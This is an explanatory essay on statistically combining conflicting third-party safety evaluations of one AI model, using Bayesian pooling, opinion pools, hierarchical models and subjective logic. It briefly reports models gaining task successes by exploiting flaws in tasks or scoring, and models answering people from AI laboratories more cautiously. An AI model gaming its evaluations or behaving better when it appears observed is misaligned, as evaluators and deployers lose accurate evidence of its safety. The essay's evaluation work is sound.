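# Combining conflicting safety evaluations of one AI model from several evaluators

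## The problem of several safety reports on one model

A safety evaluation of an AI model tests whether the model causes harm, or could help someone cause it, under conditions the evaluator sets. The evaluator gives the model questions or tasks, scores its output and reports the result. A deployer, an organisation deciding whether and how to use the model, often cannot repeat the tests, so it relies on evaluators' reports. Prominent models have several such reports. The evaluators differ in skill, in their ties to the developer and in how much testing they did, and sometimes one passes a model that another fails.

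Official guidance for evaluators does not cover the case of several safety reports on one model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together evaluation bodies from nine countries and the European Union, issued its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It explains how to choose and run a test but leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. Deployers may soon have more results to interpret. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask each leading AI company to host several evaluation organisations and to let them share where their conclusions differ.

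### Who reports on a model

Developers publish their own results in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 concludes that the model is far from able to replace the company's research staff, and adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". That sentence is the developer's summary of outside work, so a deployer who counts it as a second report is relying on the developer's wording. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and by Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly work against their developers. The general complaint about developers' reports is that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence said at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's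 *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

Specialist firms and nonprofits also test models, often by arrangement with the developer and sometimes in a hurry. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Such evaluators have mostly worked through external interfaces, as GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out. More recently, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people from Apollo would spend four months working within OpenAI. What a deployer can read depends partly on who pays for such work and who may publish it.

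Government institutes such as AISI can draw on national-security expertise that other testers lack. Academics and independent laboratories choose their own questions. Users also evaluate models informally by flagging bad answers, and the GPT-6 Astra card has a section on the model's performance in cases that users flagged. But nobody counts the conversations in which nothing went wrong, so complaints alone don't give a failure rate.

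Some evaluations use an automated judge, usually a language model that grades another model's responses. Automated judges make large tests affordable, and NAAIMES recommends checking their scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Reports from several organisations may also rely on the same judge. If that judge wrongly labels evasive answers as refusals, all of those reports will overcount refusals.

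The UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute (AISI), wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that independent tests can check companies' claims, help developers fix weaknesses, advance the science of evaluation and keep governments informed. AISI thought the science was too young for certification, meaning confident assurance that a system is safe. On this account, a "pass" shows only what one team found in the time it had.

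The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes three kinds of third-party assessment. In confirmation, an outsider checks the developer's work, perhaps by rerunning the same tests with the same prompts and scoring. In robustness assessment, the outsider uses a different method. In supplementation, the outsider lends the developer expertise or staff, and may not judge the developer's claims at all. The distinction matters when combining reports because a successful rerun makes a coding error less likely but repeats any flaw in the test's design. The Forum argues that confidence in the model's safety properties should rise when several parties reach similar conclusions by different methods.

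### When two claims really conflict

Here, a claim is an evaluator's statement that a named model version does or does not meet a stated safety requirement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also proposes building assessments around verifying or falsifying specific safety claims. Two claims conflict only if they answer the same question, and many apparent conflicts disappear once the details are known.

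Safety reports on one model can conflict because they cover different versions of it. SecureBio tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared one underlying model but had different safeguards. One early variant, with the biological filters around the model switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. So "GPT-6.2 Astra refuses these requests" and "GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refuses them" could both have been honest reports, written in the same few weeks. To decide which to believe, a deployer would have needed to know which version was tested, with which safeguards, and when.

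An evaluator's access to the model also affects what its tests measure. AISI asks developers for the version that the public will get and a "helpful only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse. Tests on the helpful-only version measure what the model can do, while tests on the public version also measure how well the safeguards hold. A bad result on one version is therefore compatible with a good result on the other.

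Test conditions and scoring decisions can change a result substantially. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI cybersecurity test in which raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still improving at the largest budget. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million could have reported a much weaker and apparently safer model. The playbook also describes work by METR, a nonprofit that estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, an AI agent can complete. METR got two defensible estimates for GPT-5.4 from the same set of runs. The first was about 13 hours. The second was about 6 hours, after METR excluded successes that human reviewers found the model had gained by exploiting flaws in the tasks or their scoring.

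A model's behaviour can also depend on who appears to be asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that the laboratory Transluce varied the questioner's apparent identity while keeping the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer people from AI laboratories more cautiously. An evaluator that tests under its own name may therefore see slightly better behaviour than customers will.

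Reports can also differ because they use different kinds of test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tests of a model's outputs from tests of what people achieve with the model. A benchmark can correctly show that a model gives accurate laboratory instructions, while a study correctly shows that volunteers plan no better with the model than with a search engine. CSET also stresses that both kinds of test measure a stand-in for the real danger, since nobody carries out an attack to see whether it works.

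Evaluators can also reach different verdicts because they set different thresholds for passing. If two evaluators both find that a model handles 90% of scenarios safely, but one requires 85% and the other 95%, the model will pass one evaluation and fail the other. A deployer who sees only the verdicts will think the evaluators disagree about how the model behaves. AISI aimed to decide in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that without technical standards, assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare.

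Safety reports do not reliably include the details needed to compare them. *Audit Cards* (2025), based on a survey of 28 earlier works, lists six kinds of context that evaluators should supply, including who the auditor is, what the evaluation covered and what access the auditor had. A deployer who finds such details missing should ask for them before combining the results, because no method of combination can correct for evaluators having addressed different questions.

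### Four properties that people run together

When the claims do match, people tend to ask how much they "trust" each report, but the word can mean at least four different things.

An evaluator's reliability is how often its verdicts are right. Measuring it requires both the rate at which the evaluator passes safe models and the rate at which it passes unsafe ones, because a single accuracy figure can mislead. If 80 of 100 models are safe, an evaluator that passes every model without testing it is right 80% of the time, but its reports don't help distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Deployers rarely know the two rates and must estimate them, perhaps from how evaluators disagree with one another.

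For combining reports, evaluators are independent if one's error on a question doesn't change how likely another is to err on it. The AI Evaluator Forum uses "independence" to mean freedom from the developer, which requires that the developer doesn't own the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment depends on the findings. That freedom removes only one reason for evaluators to err in the same direction. Two careful nonprofits with no ties to the developer or each other can still make the same mistake if they run the same faulty software.

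Uncertainty here means a shortage of evidence. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government publication, gives the example of a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 questions. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts for chance in the selection of questions, is 74% to 89%. The interval would be wider with fewer questions, even if the evaluator were skilled and honest.

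A single probability doesn't distinguish conflict, where there is strong evidence on both sides, from uncertainty, where there is little evidence either way. One deployer might have no reports and put the chance that a model is safe at 50%, while another has two large, careful studies with opposite verdicts and also says 50%. The first needs some testing done, while the second already has plenty of test results and needs to find out why the studies disagree.

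### Odds, likelihood ratios and the Beta distribution

Three pieces of mathematics make these ideas precise enough to calculate with.

Prior odds express what the deployer believes before reading the reports. If 30 of 40 comparable earlier models met the requirement, the prior odds that a new one does are 30 to 10, or 3 to 1. These odds equal a probability of 75%.

The likelihood ratio measures how far a report should move those odds. It is the number of times more probable the report is if the model is safe than if it is unsafe. Take an evaluator who passes 80% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. A pass from this evaluator has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The rule for updating is

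new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

so a pass takes odds of 3 to 1 up to 12 to 1, a probability of about 92%. A fail has a ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, which takes the same 3 to 1 down to 3 to 4, or about 43%. A ratio of exactly 1 moves nothing, and that is the ratio of every report from the evaluator who passes all models without looking.

The Beta distribution describes what a person knows about an unknown rate, such as the share of scenarios that a model handles safely, after counting some successes and failures. It is a curve over all rates from 0 to 1 that is higher at more plausible rates. Someone who starts with every rate equally plausible and sees *s* successes and *f* failures ends with the curve Beta(*s* + 1, *f* + 1). Its average is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2).

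For 5 successes in 6 trials, the curve is Beta(6, 2), with an average of 6/8 = 75%, and the middle 95% of the area under it runs from about 42% to 96%. For ISED's 83 successes in 100, the curve is Beta(84, 18), with an average of 82%, and the middle 95% runs from 74% to 89%, matching ISED's interval. The raw success rates are almost identical, but six trials are too few to tell whether the model fails one time in twenty or more than half the time.

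### Two passes and a fail

Suppose a deployer has three reports on one model, from evaluators A, B and C. The evaluators tested the same version in the same month, against the same safety requirement and threshold, so their claims are about the same thing.

| Evaluator | Scenarios tested | Handled safely | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 18 | Pass |
| B | 18 | 18 | Pass |
| C | 8 | 2 | Fail |

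Each evaluator passes a safe model 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time. These percentages describe verdicts on whole models, not single scenarios. Before reading the reports, the deployer thinks the model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, so the prior odds are even. The deployer does not know whether A and B used the same test software.

Chance in the choice of scenarios is a poor explanation for the split. A and C ran 26 scenarios in total and saw six failures, all among C's eight scenarios. If their tests had been equally hard and equally strict, this would happen only about once in 8,000 times. C may have written harder scenarios or graded harmless answers as harmful. Or A's software may miss failures, in which case B's clean result could come from the same flaw.

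There are four main positions on how the deployer should use these reports. With Bayesian pooling, the deployer treats each verdict as evidence of a certain strength and calculates a single probability that the model is safe. With subjective logic, the deployer can start from the scenario counts and keep a separate figure for how much remains unknown, so that thin evidence is not mistaken for evidence of danger. With a web of trust, the deployer judges A, B and C by whether parties it already trusts vouch for them. Under a weakest-link rule, C's fail decides the matter if it is credible, however many other evaluators pass the model. These methods were developed for other problems, such as combining expert judgements, reasoning about trust in computer networks, checking who owns an encryption key and keeping engineered systems safe.

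## Pooling the reports with Bayes' rule

A Bayesian deployer treats each safety report as fallible evidence. It multiplies its prior odds by the likelihood ratio of the reports taken together, without having to pick one evaluator to believe.

Decision analysts developed this approach for expert opinion. Peter Morris's *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974) treats an expert's stated probability as an observation whose weight depends on what the decision-maker knows about the expert. Robert Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) covers experts whose errors are correlated. A second expert's opinion adds less information the more closely their errors follow the first expert's.

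### Working the example

In the example, safe models pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones pass 30% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3 = 3 and a fail has a ratio of 0.1/0.7 = 1/7. One fail almost cancels two passes because these evaluators rarely fail a safe model.

If the evaluators err independently, the ratios multiply. Starting from even odds, two passes and a fail give

1 × 3 × 3 × 1/7 = 9/7

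or odds of 9 to 7 that the model is safe, a probability of 56%.

Suppose that B ran A's software on A's scenarios and was certain to reach the same verdict. Once A has passed the model, B will pass it whether or not it is safe, so B's pass has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds that the model is safe drop to 3 to 7, a probability of 30%, even though two of the three evaluators passed it.

The deployer doesn't know which of these stories is true, and it can put that doubt into the calculation too. Let *c* be the probability, before anyone reports, that B would simply repeat A. The two passes together then have a likelihood ratio of

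(0.9*c* + 0.81(1 − *c*)) / (0.3*c* + 0.09(1 − *c*))

If *c*, the probability that B copied A, is 50%, the ratio is about 4.4 instead of 9, and the model has a 39% chance of being safe after C's fail. A *c* of only 13% would put that chance at 50%, removing the lean towards "safe".

Defenders of the Bayesian approach can make the bolder claim that any other coherent rule is a Bayesian one with unstated assumptions. If three evaluators each return a pass or a fail, there are eight possible patterns of verdicts. A rule for combining the verdicts assigns each pattern a probability that the model is safe. The deployer also expects each pattern to occur with some frequency. If the average of the eight probabilities, weighted by those expected frequencies, equals the prior, then there is a joint model (a full account of how often each pattern occurs for safe and for unsafe models) under which Bayes'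 rule gives exactly the same answers. If no set of expected frequencies makes the average equal the prior, the rule is flawed. For example, a rule that raised the probability of safety whatever the verdicts were would let the deployer raise it before reading any of the reports.

Suppose a deployer uses the share of passes as the probability that the model is safe. Two passes and a fail then give 67%, and three passes give 100%, which assumes that three evaluators never all pass an unsafe model. With the error rates in the example, three independent evaluators would all pass an unsafe model 2.7% of the time, and copying would make this more common. Writing down the joint model makes such an assumption explicit, but it is a separate and serious problem whether the deployer can write down the right one.

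### Averaging probabilities

Many people faced with conflicting probabilities would just average them. The plain version is the linear opinion pool, a weighted average in which the weights add up to 1. The logarithmic pool, also called the geometric pool, averages on the scale of log odds. For a yes-or-no claim and two evaluators with weights *w* and 1 − *w*, it is

pooled odds = (first odds)^*w* × (second odds)^(1 − *w*)

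An example with only A and C shows how the methods differ. From even odds, A's pass alone would raise the chance that the model is safe to 75%, and C's fail alone would lower it to 12.5%. The table gives the results with equal weights, next to a case in which both evaluators arrive at 75%.

| Method | 75% and 12.5% | 75% and 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 44% | 75% |
| Logarithmic pool | 40% | 75% |
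| Bayes' rule, independent errors | 30% | 90% |

The second column shows the bigger difference. If two evaluators separately found good evidence of safety, the deployer should be more confident than with either report alone. Bayes' rule has that effect, whereas neither average can go above the higher of the two numbers.

Christian Genest and James Zidek's survey *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986) collected the known properties of such pools. The linear and logarithmic pools each have a property that the other lacks. With the linear pool, the combined probability of an event depends only on the probabilities that the evaluators gave to that event. This is not true of the logarithmic pool. Suppose two evaluators both put the chance that a model is safe at 50%. One splits the rest into 40% for a minor flaw and 10% for a severe flaw, and the other splits it into 10% for a minor flaw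 and 40% for a severe one. The linear pool puts the chance of safety at 50%, but the logarithmic pool over the three outcomes puts it at 56%, which is higher than either evaluator gave. The increase comes from the evaluators' disagreement about the kind of flaw.

A weakness of the linear pool is that its answer depends on whether new evidence is applied before or after averaging. Suppose everyone agrees that a further test result is three times as probable if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. The result raises A's probability of safety from 75% to 90% and C's from 12.5% to 30%, and the average of the updated figures is 60%. A deployer who averages first gets 43.75%, which the new result raises to 70%. The logarithmic pool gives 66% in either order.

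An extreme opinion also has more influence on the logarithmic pool than on the linear one. If C's figure were 0.1%, the linear pool with A would still give 38%, while the logarithmic pool would give 5%. If any evaluator with nonzero weight reports exactly zero, the logarithmic pool is zero, however many others disagree. A deployer may want this when a finding of danger is credible, but it also lets the most overconfident evaluator overrule the rest.

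Dietrich and List's *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* concludes that linear pooling can be justified on procedural grounds, as a fair way to give several parties a say, but not on epistemic grounds, as a way to find out what is true. It accepts epistemic justifications for geometric pooling and for multiplicative pooling, which multiplies the probabilities and then rescales them. Multiplicative pooling suits evaluators who each hold private information, while geometric pooling suits evaluators who are all judging the same information. The deployer should therefore use multiplicative pooling if A and B ran separate tests, and take the geometric average if both mostly read the developer's system card.

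Multiplying the evaluators' odds counts the prior more than once, which distorts the result when the prior isn't even. Suppose two evaluators have tested nothing, and both start at 75% because three-quarters of earlier models were safe. Multiplying their odds would give 90%. Bayes' rule avoids this by multiplying the likelihood ratios and applying the prior once. A deployer who has only verdicts and error rates can therefore use Bayes' rule and skip the pools. The pools are more useful when an evaluator gives a bare probability without explaining what went into it.

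### Giving each evaluator its own offset

The calculations above use the verdicts and ignore the counts. The simplest way to include the counts is to add them up. Across A, B and C, the model handled 38 of 44 scenarios safely, or 86%. If every rate of safe handling is equally plausible at the start, the posterior distribution for the model's rate is Beta(39, 7), and its middle 95% runs from about 73% to 94%.

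But the total would be the same if the evaluators had closely agreed, with A reporting 15 of 18, B 16 of 18 and C 7 of 8. Adding up the counts hides that C's rate is 25% while A's and B's are 100%. It also gives A and B most of the weight simply because they ran 36 of the 44 scenarios.

A hierarchical model keeps the evaluators apart while still letting each one's results inform the estimates for the others. In a simple version, evaluator *j* runs *n* scenarios and the model handles *s* of them safely:

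*s*ⱼ ~ Binomial(*n*ⱼ, *p*ⱼ)

log odds of *p*ⱼ = *m* + *b*ⱼ

*b*ⱼ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Here *p*ⱼ is the share of scenarios that the AI model would handle safely if evaluator *j* kept testing indefinitely, and *m* represents what an average evaluator would find. The offset *b*ⱼ is positive for an evaluator with easy scenarios or lenient grading and negative for a harsh one. The spread σ measures how much evaluators differ, and the deployer estimates it from the data with the other unknowns. If σ is zero, all evaluators share one rate and the deployer can add up their counts. When σ is very large, the deployer estimates each evaluator's rate almost entirely from that evaluator's own results.

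In the example, the counts are strong evidence that the evaluators' rates differ. They are about 450 times more probable if each evaluator's rate is drawn separately from a uniform distribution than if all three share one rate, even when that shared rate is the one that fits the counts best.

The resulting compromise is known as partial pooling. It is easiest to calculate in a version that replaces the normal distribution with a Beta distribution, which has a mean and a strength measured in imaginary scenarios. The estimate for each evaluator is then

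(mean × strength + *s*) / (strength + *n*)

The mean here is set at 75%, the plain average of the three evaluators' rates. With a strength of 20, the estimate for C's long-run rate rises from 25% to 61%, and those for A and B fall from 100% to 87%. With a strength of 2, the estimate is 35% for C and 97.5% for A and B. The observed counts are nearly 400 times more probable with a strength of 2 than with 20, so in this case the deployer should pool only lightly.

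Three evaluators are too few to estimate the spread precisely, so the prior on σ will matter a lot. A more serious limitation is that the model assumes the offsets average zero, meaning that evaluators' errors cancel out in the long run. If A and B both use software that misses failures, *m* will be too high, and nothing in the fitted model will show it. We can therefore use a hierarchical model to estimate how much the evaluators conflict, but not to determine which of them is right.

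### What the existing tools model

Several tools apply hierarchical or other Bayesian models to AI tests. The best developed is probably *HiBayES*, which Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) designed at AISI for layered data. Repeated attempts are grouped into questions, questions into subdomains, and subdomains into wider domains such as coding or reasoning, all within a given AI model. Estimates at each level inform the others.

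One of their tests has the same problem as the 38 of 44. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers, and HiBayES estimated its success rates at 47% and 84%, respectively. A raw average over all the answers is about 78%, because there were more than five times as many reasoning answers. The HiBayES estimate of overall performance fell midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to span both. A deployer who replaced "domain" with "evaluator" would have roughly the model described above. Luettgau and colleagues say the framework can also estimate the effects of testing conditions, so an evaluator term could be added, but the evaluating organisation isn't one of their levels.

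*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the deployer's problem. Its statistical model covers differences between graders, the people and automated judges who score an AI model's answers. Each grader has its own offset, drawn from one normal distribution for people and another for automated judges, and the analysis estimates the centre and spread of both. This makes it possible to distinguish a consistently strict grader from an erratic one.

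In Dubois and colleagues' simulated data, Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between graders, was below zero, which is worse than chance. Agreement rose substantially after they subtracted each grader's estimated offset, so most of the disagreement came from some graders being consistently stricter than others. The same correction would be useful to a deployer comparing A, B and C, but harder to make. Every grader in the simulation scored the same answers, while separate organisations often test with different scenarios. Elsewhere in the paper, Dubois and colleagues also suggest treating the human scores as a form of ground truth, and the deployer has no agreed reference among A, B and C.

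Other tools focus on variation within one evaluator's test. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, give every prompt its own Beta curve so they can estimate the rate on the worst prompt as well as the average. This is useful for safety because a model that refuses 99 harmful requests and reliably answers the hundredth still has a good average. They also point out that if the judge's scores vary from run to run, the estimate describes the whole evaluation pipeline and not just the AI system. They leave separating the two outside their scope, though it is most of what a deployer comparing several pipelines has to do.

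*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a tool that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough. In nine validation settings, it would have cut 57% to 97% of the planned trials and reached conclusions equivalent to those of the full run. Because even rare successes can matter, optstop applies a stricter stopping rule at success rates below 1%, treating the uncertainty interval as five times wider than it is.

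If evaluators adopt such tools, deployers will receive reports whose sample sizes depended on the results as they came in. Bayesian pooling works fairly well on such reports. Kher and colleagues note that their Bayesian estimates remain valid when earlier answers determine which prompts to run next, while some conventional confidence intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance.

Intervals computed from counts alone may also be too narrow. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than the binomial distribution predicts, especially for AI agents. They got a markedly better fit on two benchmarks by adding a parameter for the extra variation. If the same is true of the scenarios in the example, C's bad result is a little less surprising than the binomial calculation suggests, and the deployer should widen its intervals for all three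 evaluators.

None of this is standard practice yet. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods and finds that those that ignore the layers in the data give biased estimates, but it also notes that hierarchical models remain largely absent from AI evaluation. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a tool whose developers chose a frequentist approach over a Bayesian one, judging a method by how often it would be right over many repetitions. The paper concedes that one of its own recommendations for confidence intervals is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods. It considers the choice between the two approaches less important than the current habit of reporting no uncertainty at all, or of running statistics on an automated judge's raw scores.

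These tools mainly model variation between questions, tasks, runs and graders. A deployer with reports from three organisations would have to add variation between organisations to the model, and would usually have only a handful of organisations from which to estimate it.

### Unknown priors and unknown error rates

The main objection to Bayesian pooling is that the deployer doesn't have the numbers the method requires. The example assumed even prior odds and the same known error rates for every evaluator, and the answer depends heavily on these figures. Suppose C wrongly fails 2% of safe models instead of 10%, with everything else unchanged and the evaluators independent. The chance that the model is safe falls from 56% to 20%. If C wrongly fails 30% of safe models, the chance rises from 56% to 79%. A deployer could easily be unsure whether C's rate is 2% or 30%.

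Joint error rates are even harder to estimate. If the evaluators are independent, the deployer needs two error rates for each, so five evaluators require ten. If they aren't, it needs the probability of every pattern of verdicts, once for safe models and once for unsafe ones. Five evaluators can return 32 patterns, and because each set of probabilities sums to one, the deployer must estimate 62 numbers. No deployer has seen enough models whose true safety later became clear to estimate that many. A deployer can try to measure how correlated the evaluators' errors are, or use the Dawid–Skene method to infer error rates from patterns of disagreement, but both require data on many questions.

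The usual defence of priors is that they are explicit, so, as Luettgau and colleagues argue, others can criticise them. They recommend mildly informative priors and checking what those priors imply before the data come in. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) suggests using results from an older version of an AI model as the prior for a newer one. It also proves that with a uniform prior, its Bayesian estimates rank AI models exactly as plain averages do, so using Bayesian methods doesn't in itself bring subjective opinion into the ranking. These replies are reasonable for priors about success rates on test questions, but less convincing for the chance that two organisations share a blind spot, since few deployers have any track record from which to estimate it.

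Another reply is to use imprecise probability, which doesn't require the deployer to claim to know a single number. The deployer starts with a set of priors, updates each one and reports the range of answers. Elkin and Pettigrew include this approach in their survey of opinion pooling, alongside the linear and multiplicative rules.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, turned the idea into a method called HIP-LLM. They introduce it with a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10. With the single prior Beta(2, 2), the estimated chance of heads is 36%. If each of the prior's two numbers may be anything from 1 to 3, the estimate runs from 29% to 43%. (The paper prints 31% to 38%, which is too narrow for those priors.)

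HIP-LLM describes an AI model's success rates in several layers. Each task area, such as basic Python programming, has its own success rate. The rates within a wider domain, such as coding, come from a common Beta distribution with an unknown mean and strength, as in the partial pooling above. The assessor expresses beliefs about that mean and strength through four more numbers, each given as an interval. The software repeats the calculation for many combinations of values within the intervals, 160 per domain in the paper's main experiments, and reports the lowest and highest results.

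The assessor also states how often each kind of task will come up in actual use. For some AI models, overall accuracy depends heavily on these frequencies. GPT-4o answered 91% of the questions correctly on one reading benchmark and 55% on another. If the second kind of question makes up 10% of use, its overall accuracy is about 87%, and if it makes up 90%, about 59%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same change lowers overall accuracy only from 89% to 85%. Two evaluators who mix their tasks differently could therefore report very different overall accuracy for GPT-4o without either making a mistake. The deployer should reweight the evaluators' results to match its own intended use before treating them as conflicting.

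HIP-LLM can also give the chance that an AI model completes a number of future tasks without failure, which is often what a deployer cares about. With a uniform prior and A's score of 18 out of 18, the simplest version of the formula gives a chance of 19/37, or only about 51%, that the next 18 scenarios would also go without a failure.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system whose true success rate was 58.6%. Their three smaller runs, with 1,900 simulated tests, each assumed a different mix of tasks. With the correct mix, the middle estimates from the different priors ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%, and the widest 90% interval ran from 54.5% to 61.0%. In all three runs, the range of middle estimates missed the true rate and the 90% interval contained it. The range of middle estimates shows only how much the choice of prior matters. It doesn't account for chance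 in which tests the system faced, which made every method's estimate slightly low in these runs.

The paper recommends that deployers making cautious decisions use the lower end of the range of middle estimates as a worst case. With the opposite luck, that value could have been above the true rate, so the lower end of the 90% interval is a better choice.

The larger runs, with 19,000 tests, should show that the priors stop mattering. But in two of the three runs, the published middle estimates for HIP-LLM lie below the bottom of its 90% interval. This is impossible by the paper's definitions, so those two runs can't be used to judge the method.

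HIP-LLM doesn't model evaluators either. It takes the definition and scoring of a failure as given, and its layers are areas of work. But the idea carries over easily to the three reports. Suppose the deployer can't defend a prior more exact than "somewhere between 30% and 70% safe" and doesn't know whether B repeats A. The chance that the model is safe is between 36% and 75% if A and B are independent, and between 16% and 50% if B repeats A. The deployer can therefore say only that the chance is between 16% and 75%, even before allowing for doubt about the evaluators' error rates.

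Even with such a wide range, the calculation can help the deployer decide what to investigate next. If the deployer asks B what software it used and learns that B ran A's software on the same scenarios, the probability that the model is safe is at most 50% for every prior in the range. The range doesn't settle whether to deploy, because that also depends on how much worse it is to approve an unsafe model than to reject a safe one.

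## Subjective logic, which keeps ignorance apart from disbelief

A deployer who can't defend a single prior can report a range of probabilities. Subjective logic is an alternative that keeps one probability but adds a separate figure for how much evidence is missing. Audun Jøsang, a computer scientist at the University of Oslo, introduced it in the 1990s and gave the fullest account in his book *Subjective Logic* (2016).

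The case for subjective logic is that a probability of 50% can mean either no evidence or plenty on both sides. Suppose one model has no test results and another has a thousand, half of them failures. The chance that the next scenario goes well is 50% for both, but the deployer should test the first model and can reject the second now. A single failure would lower the first model's figure to 33% and barely change the second's.

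### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

An opinion about a yes-or-no statement consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. Belief reflects the evidence for the statement, disbelief reflects the evidence against it, and uncertainty is the share that no evidence has yet claimed. A fourth number, the base rate *a*, is the probability the deployer would use with no evidence at all. To get back to a single probability, the deployer divides up the uncertainty according to the base rate:

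projected probability = *b* + *a* × *u*

The three main numbers come from counts. With *p* observations for the statement and *n* against it,

(*b*, *d*, *u*) = (*p*, *n*, 2) / (*p* + *n* + 2)

The untested model therefore gets (0, 0, 1), and the model with a thousand results gets about (0.499, 0.499, 0.002). With a base rate of 0.5, which the rest of this section uses, both have a projected probability of 50%.

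The 2 in the formula is a convention. With a larger constant, the deployer needs more evidence to reach the same level of uncertainty. After 18 successes in a row, the uncertainty is 0.10 with a constant of 2 but would be 0.36 with a constant of 10.

In the running example, the model handled all 18 of A's scenarios safely, so A's opinion is (18, 0, 2)/20 = (0.9, 0, 0.1). B's is the same. C saw two successes and six failures, which gives (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). These opinions concern the statement "the model will handle the next scenario safely", and their projected probabilities are 95% for A and B and 30% for C. These are not probabilities that the model meets the safety requirement, so they should not be compared with the 56% that Bayes' rule gave for the verdicts.

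### Several ways to fuse opinions

Cumulative fusion adds up the evidence behind the opinions. Across A, B and C there are 38 successes and 6 failures, so the fused opinion is (38, 6, 2)/46, or about (0.83, 0.13, 0.04). The deployer can also get there without the counts. For two opinions, the fused belief is

(*b*₁*u*₂ + *b*₂*u*₁) / (*u*₁ + *u*₂ − *u*₁*u*₂)

and disbelief follows the same pattern, so each source counts for more when the other is uncertain.

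The evidence must be independent, or the deployer will count some of it twice. If B only repeated A's test, the right totals are 20 successes and 6 failures, and the opinion becomes about (0.71, 0.21, 0.07). The projected probability falls from 85% to 75%. The copying matters much more for a claim with a threshold. Suppose the model must handle more than 90% of scenarios safely in the long run. Under the Beta distribution for these counts, the chance that it meets this requirement is about 16% if all 44 scenarios are separate evidence, but only 1.5% if B copied A.

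Subjective logic has other fusion rules for other situations. *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic* (van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl, 2018) extends two of them to any number of sources and compares all the rules on one example.

Averaging fusion takes the mean of the sources' evidence instead of the sum, and suits sources that depend on one another. Two identical reports averaged together count as one. If C is included in the average, however, A's result still gets two-thirds of the weight. A deployer who knows that B copied A should average those two and then add C's evidence cumulatively, which gives the same (0.71, 0.21, 0.07) as before.

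Weighted fusion also averages the evidence, but gives each source a weight of 1 − *u*, so more certain sources count for more. Van der Heijden and colleagues recommend it for a large group of sources that are mostly unsure but very certain about the few cases they know well. In such a group, a plain average would give too little weight to the source that knows the case.

Consensus-and-compromise fusion is for experts who back different answers, such as doctors from different specialties who suggest different causes for an illness. It first takes the belief and disbelief that all the sources share, which for A, B and C is a belief of 0.2 and no disbelief. It then multiplies the leftover belief from A and B by the leftover disbelief from C and assigns the product to "safe or unsafe", which for a yes-or-no question is uncertainty. The rule keeps leftover belief or disbelief only to the extent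 that the other sources are uncertain. Finally, it rescales these leftovers so that everything adds up to 1.

| Rule | Meant for | Result for A, B and C | Projected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Sources with separate evidence | (0.83, 0.13, 0.04) | 85% |
| Averaging | Sources that depend on one another | (0.76, 0.12, 0.12) | 82% |
| Weighted | Dependent sources of varying certainty | (0.77, 0.11, 0.12) | 83% |
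| Consensus and compromise | Experts who back different answers | (0.27, 0.01, 0.72) | 63% |

Only the last of these rules is sensitive to disagreement among the evaluators. Cumulative fusion gives an uncertainty of 0.04, which depends on how many scenarios the evaluators ran, not on how well their results agree. It would give the same fused opinion for the closely matching results considered earlier (15 of 18, 16 of 18 and 7 of 8). Consensus-and-compromise fusion gives an uncertainty of 0.72 for the real reports and 0.002 for the matching ones.

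The rule has drawbacks too. An uncertainty of 0.002 is far too low for 44 scenarios. In the real case, almost all of C's disbelief has turned into uncertainty, so a deployer who looks only at disbelief would miss that C saw six failures. The rule is safe to use only if high uncertainty stops a deployment just as high disbelief would.

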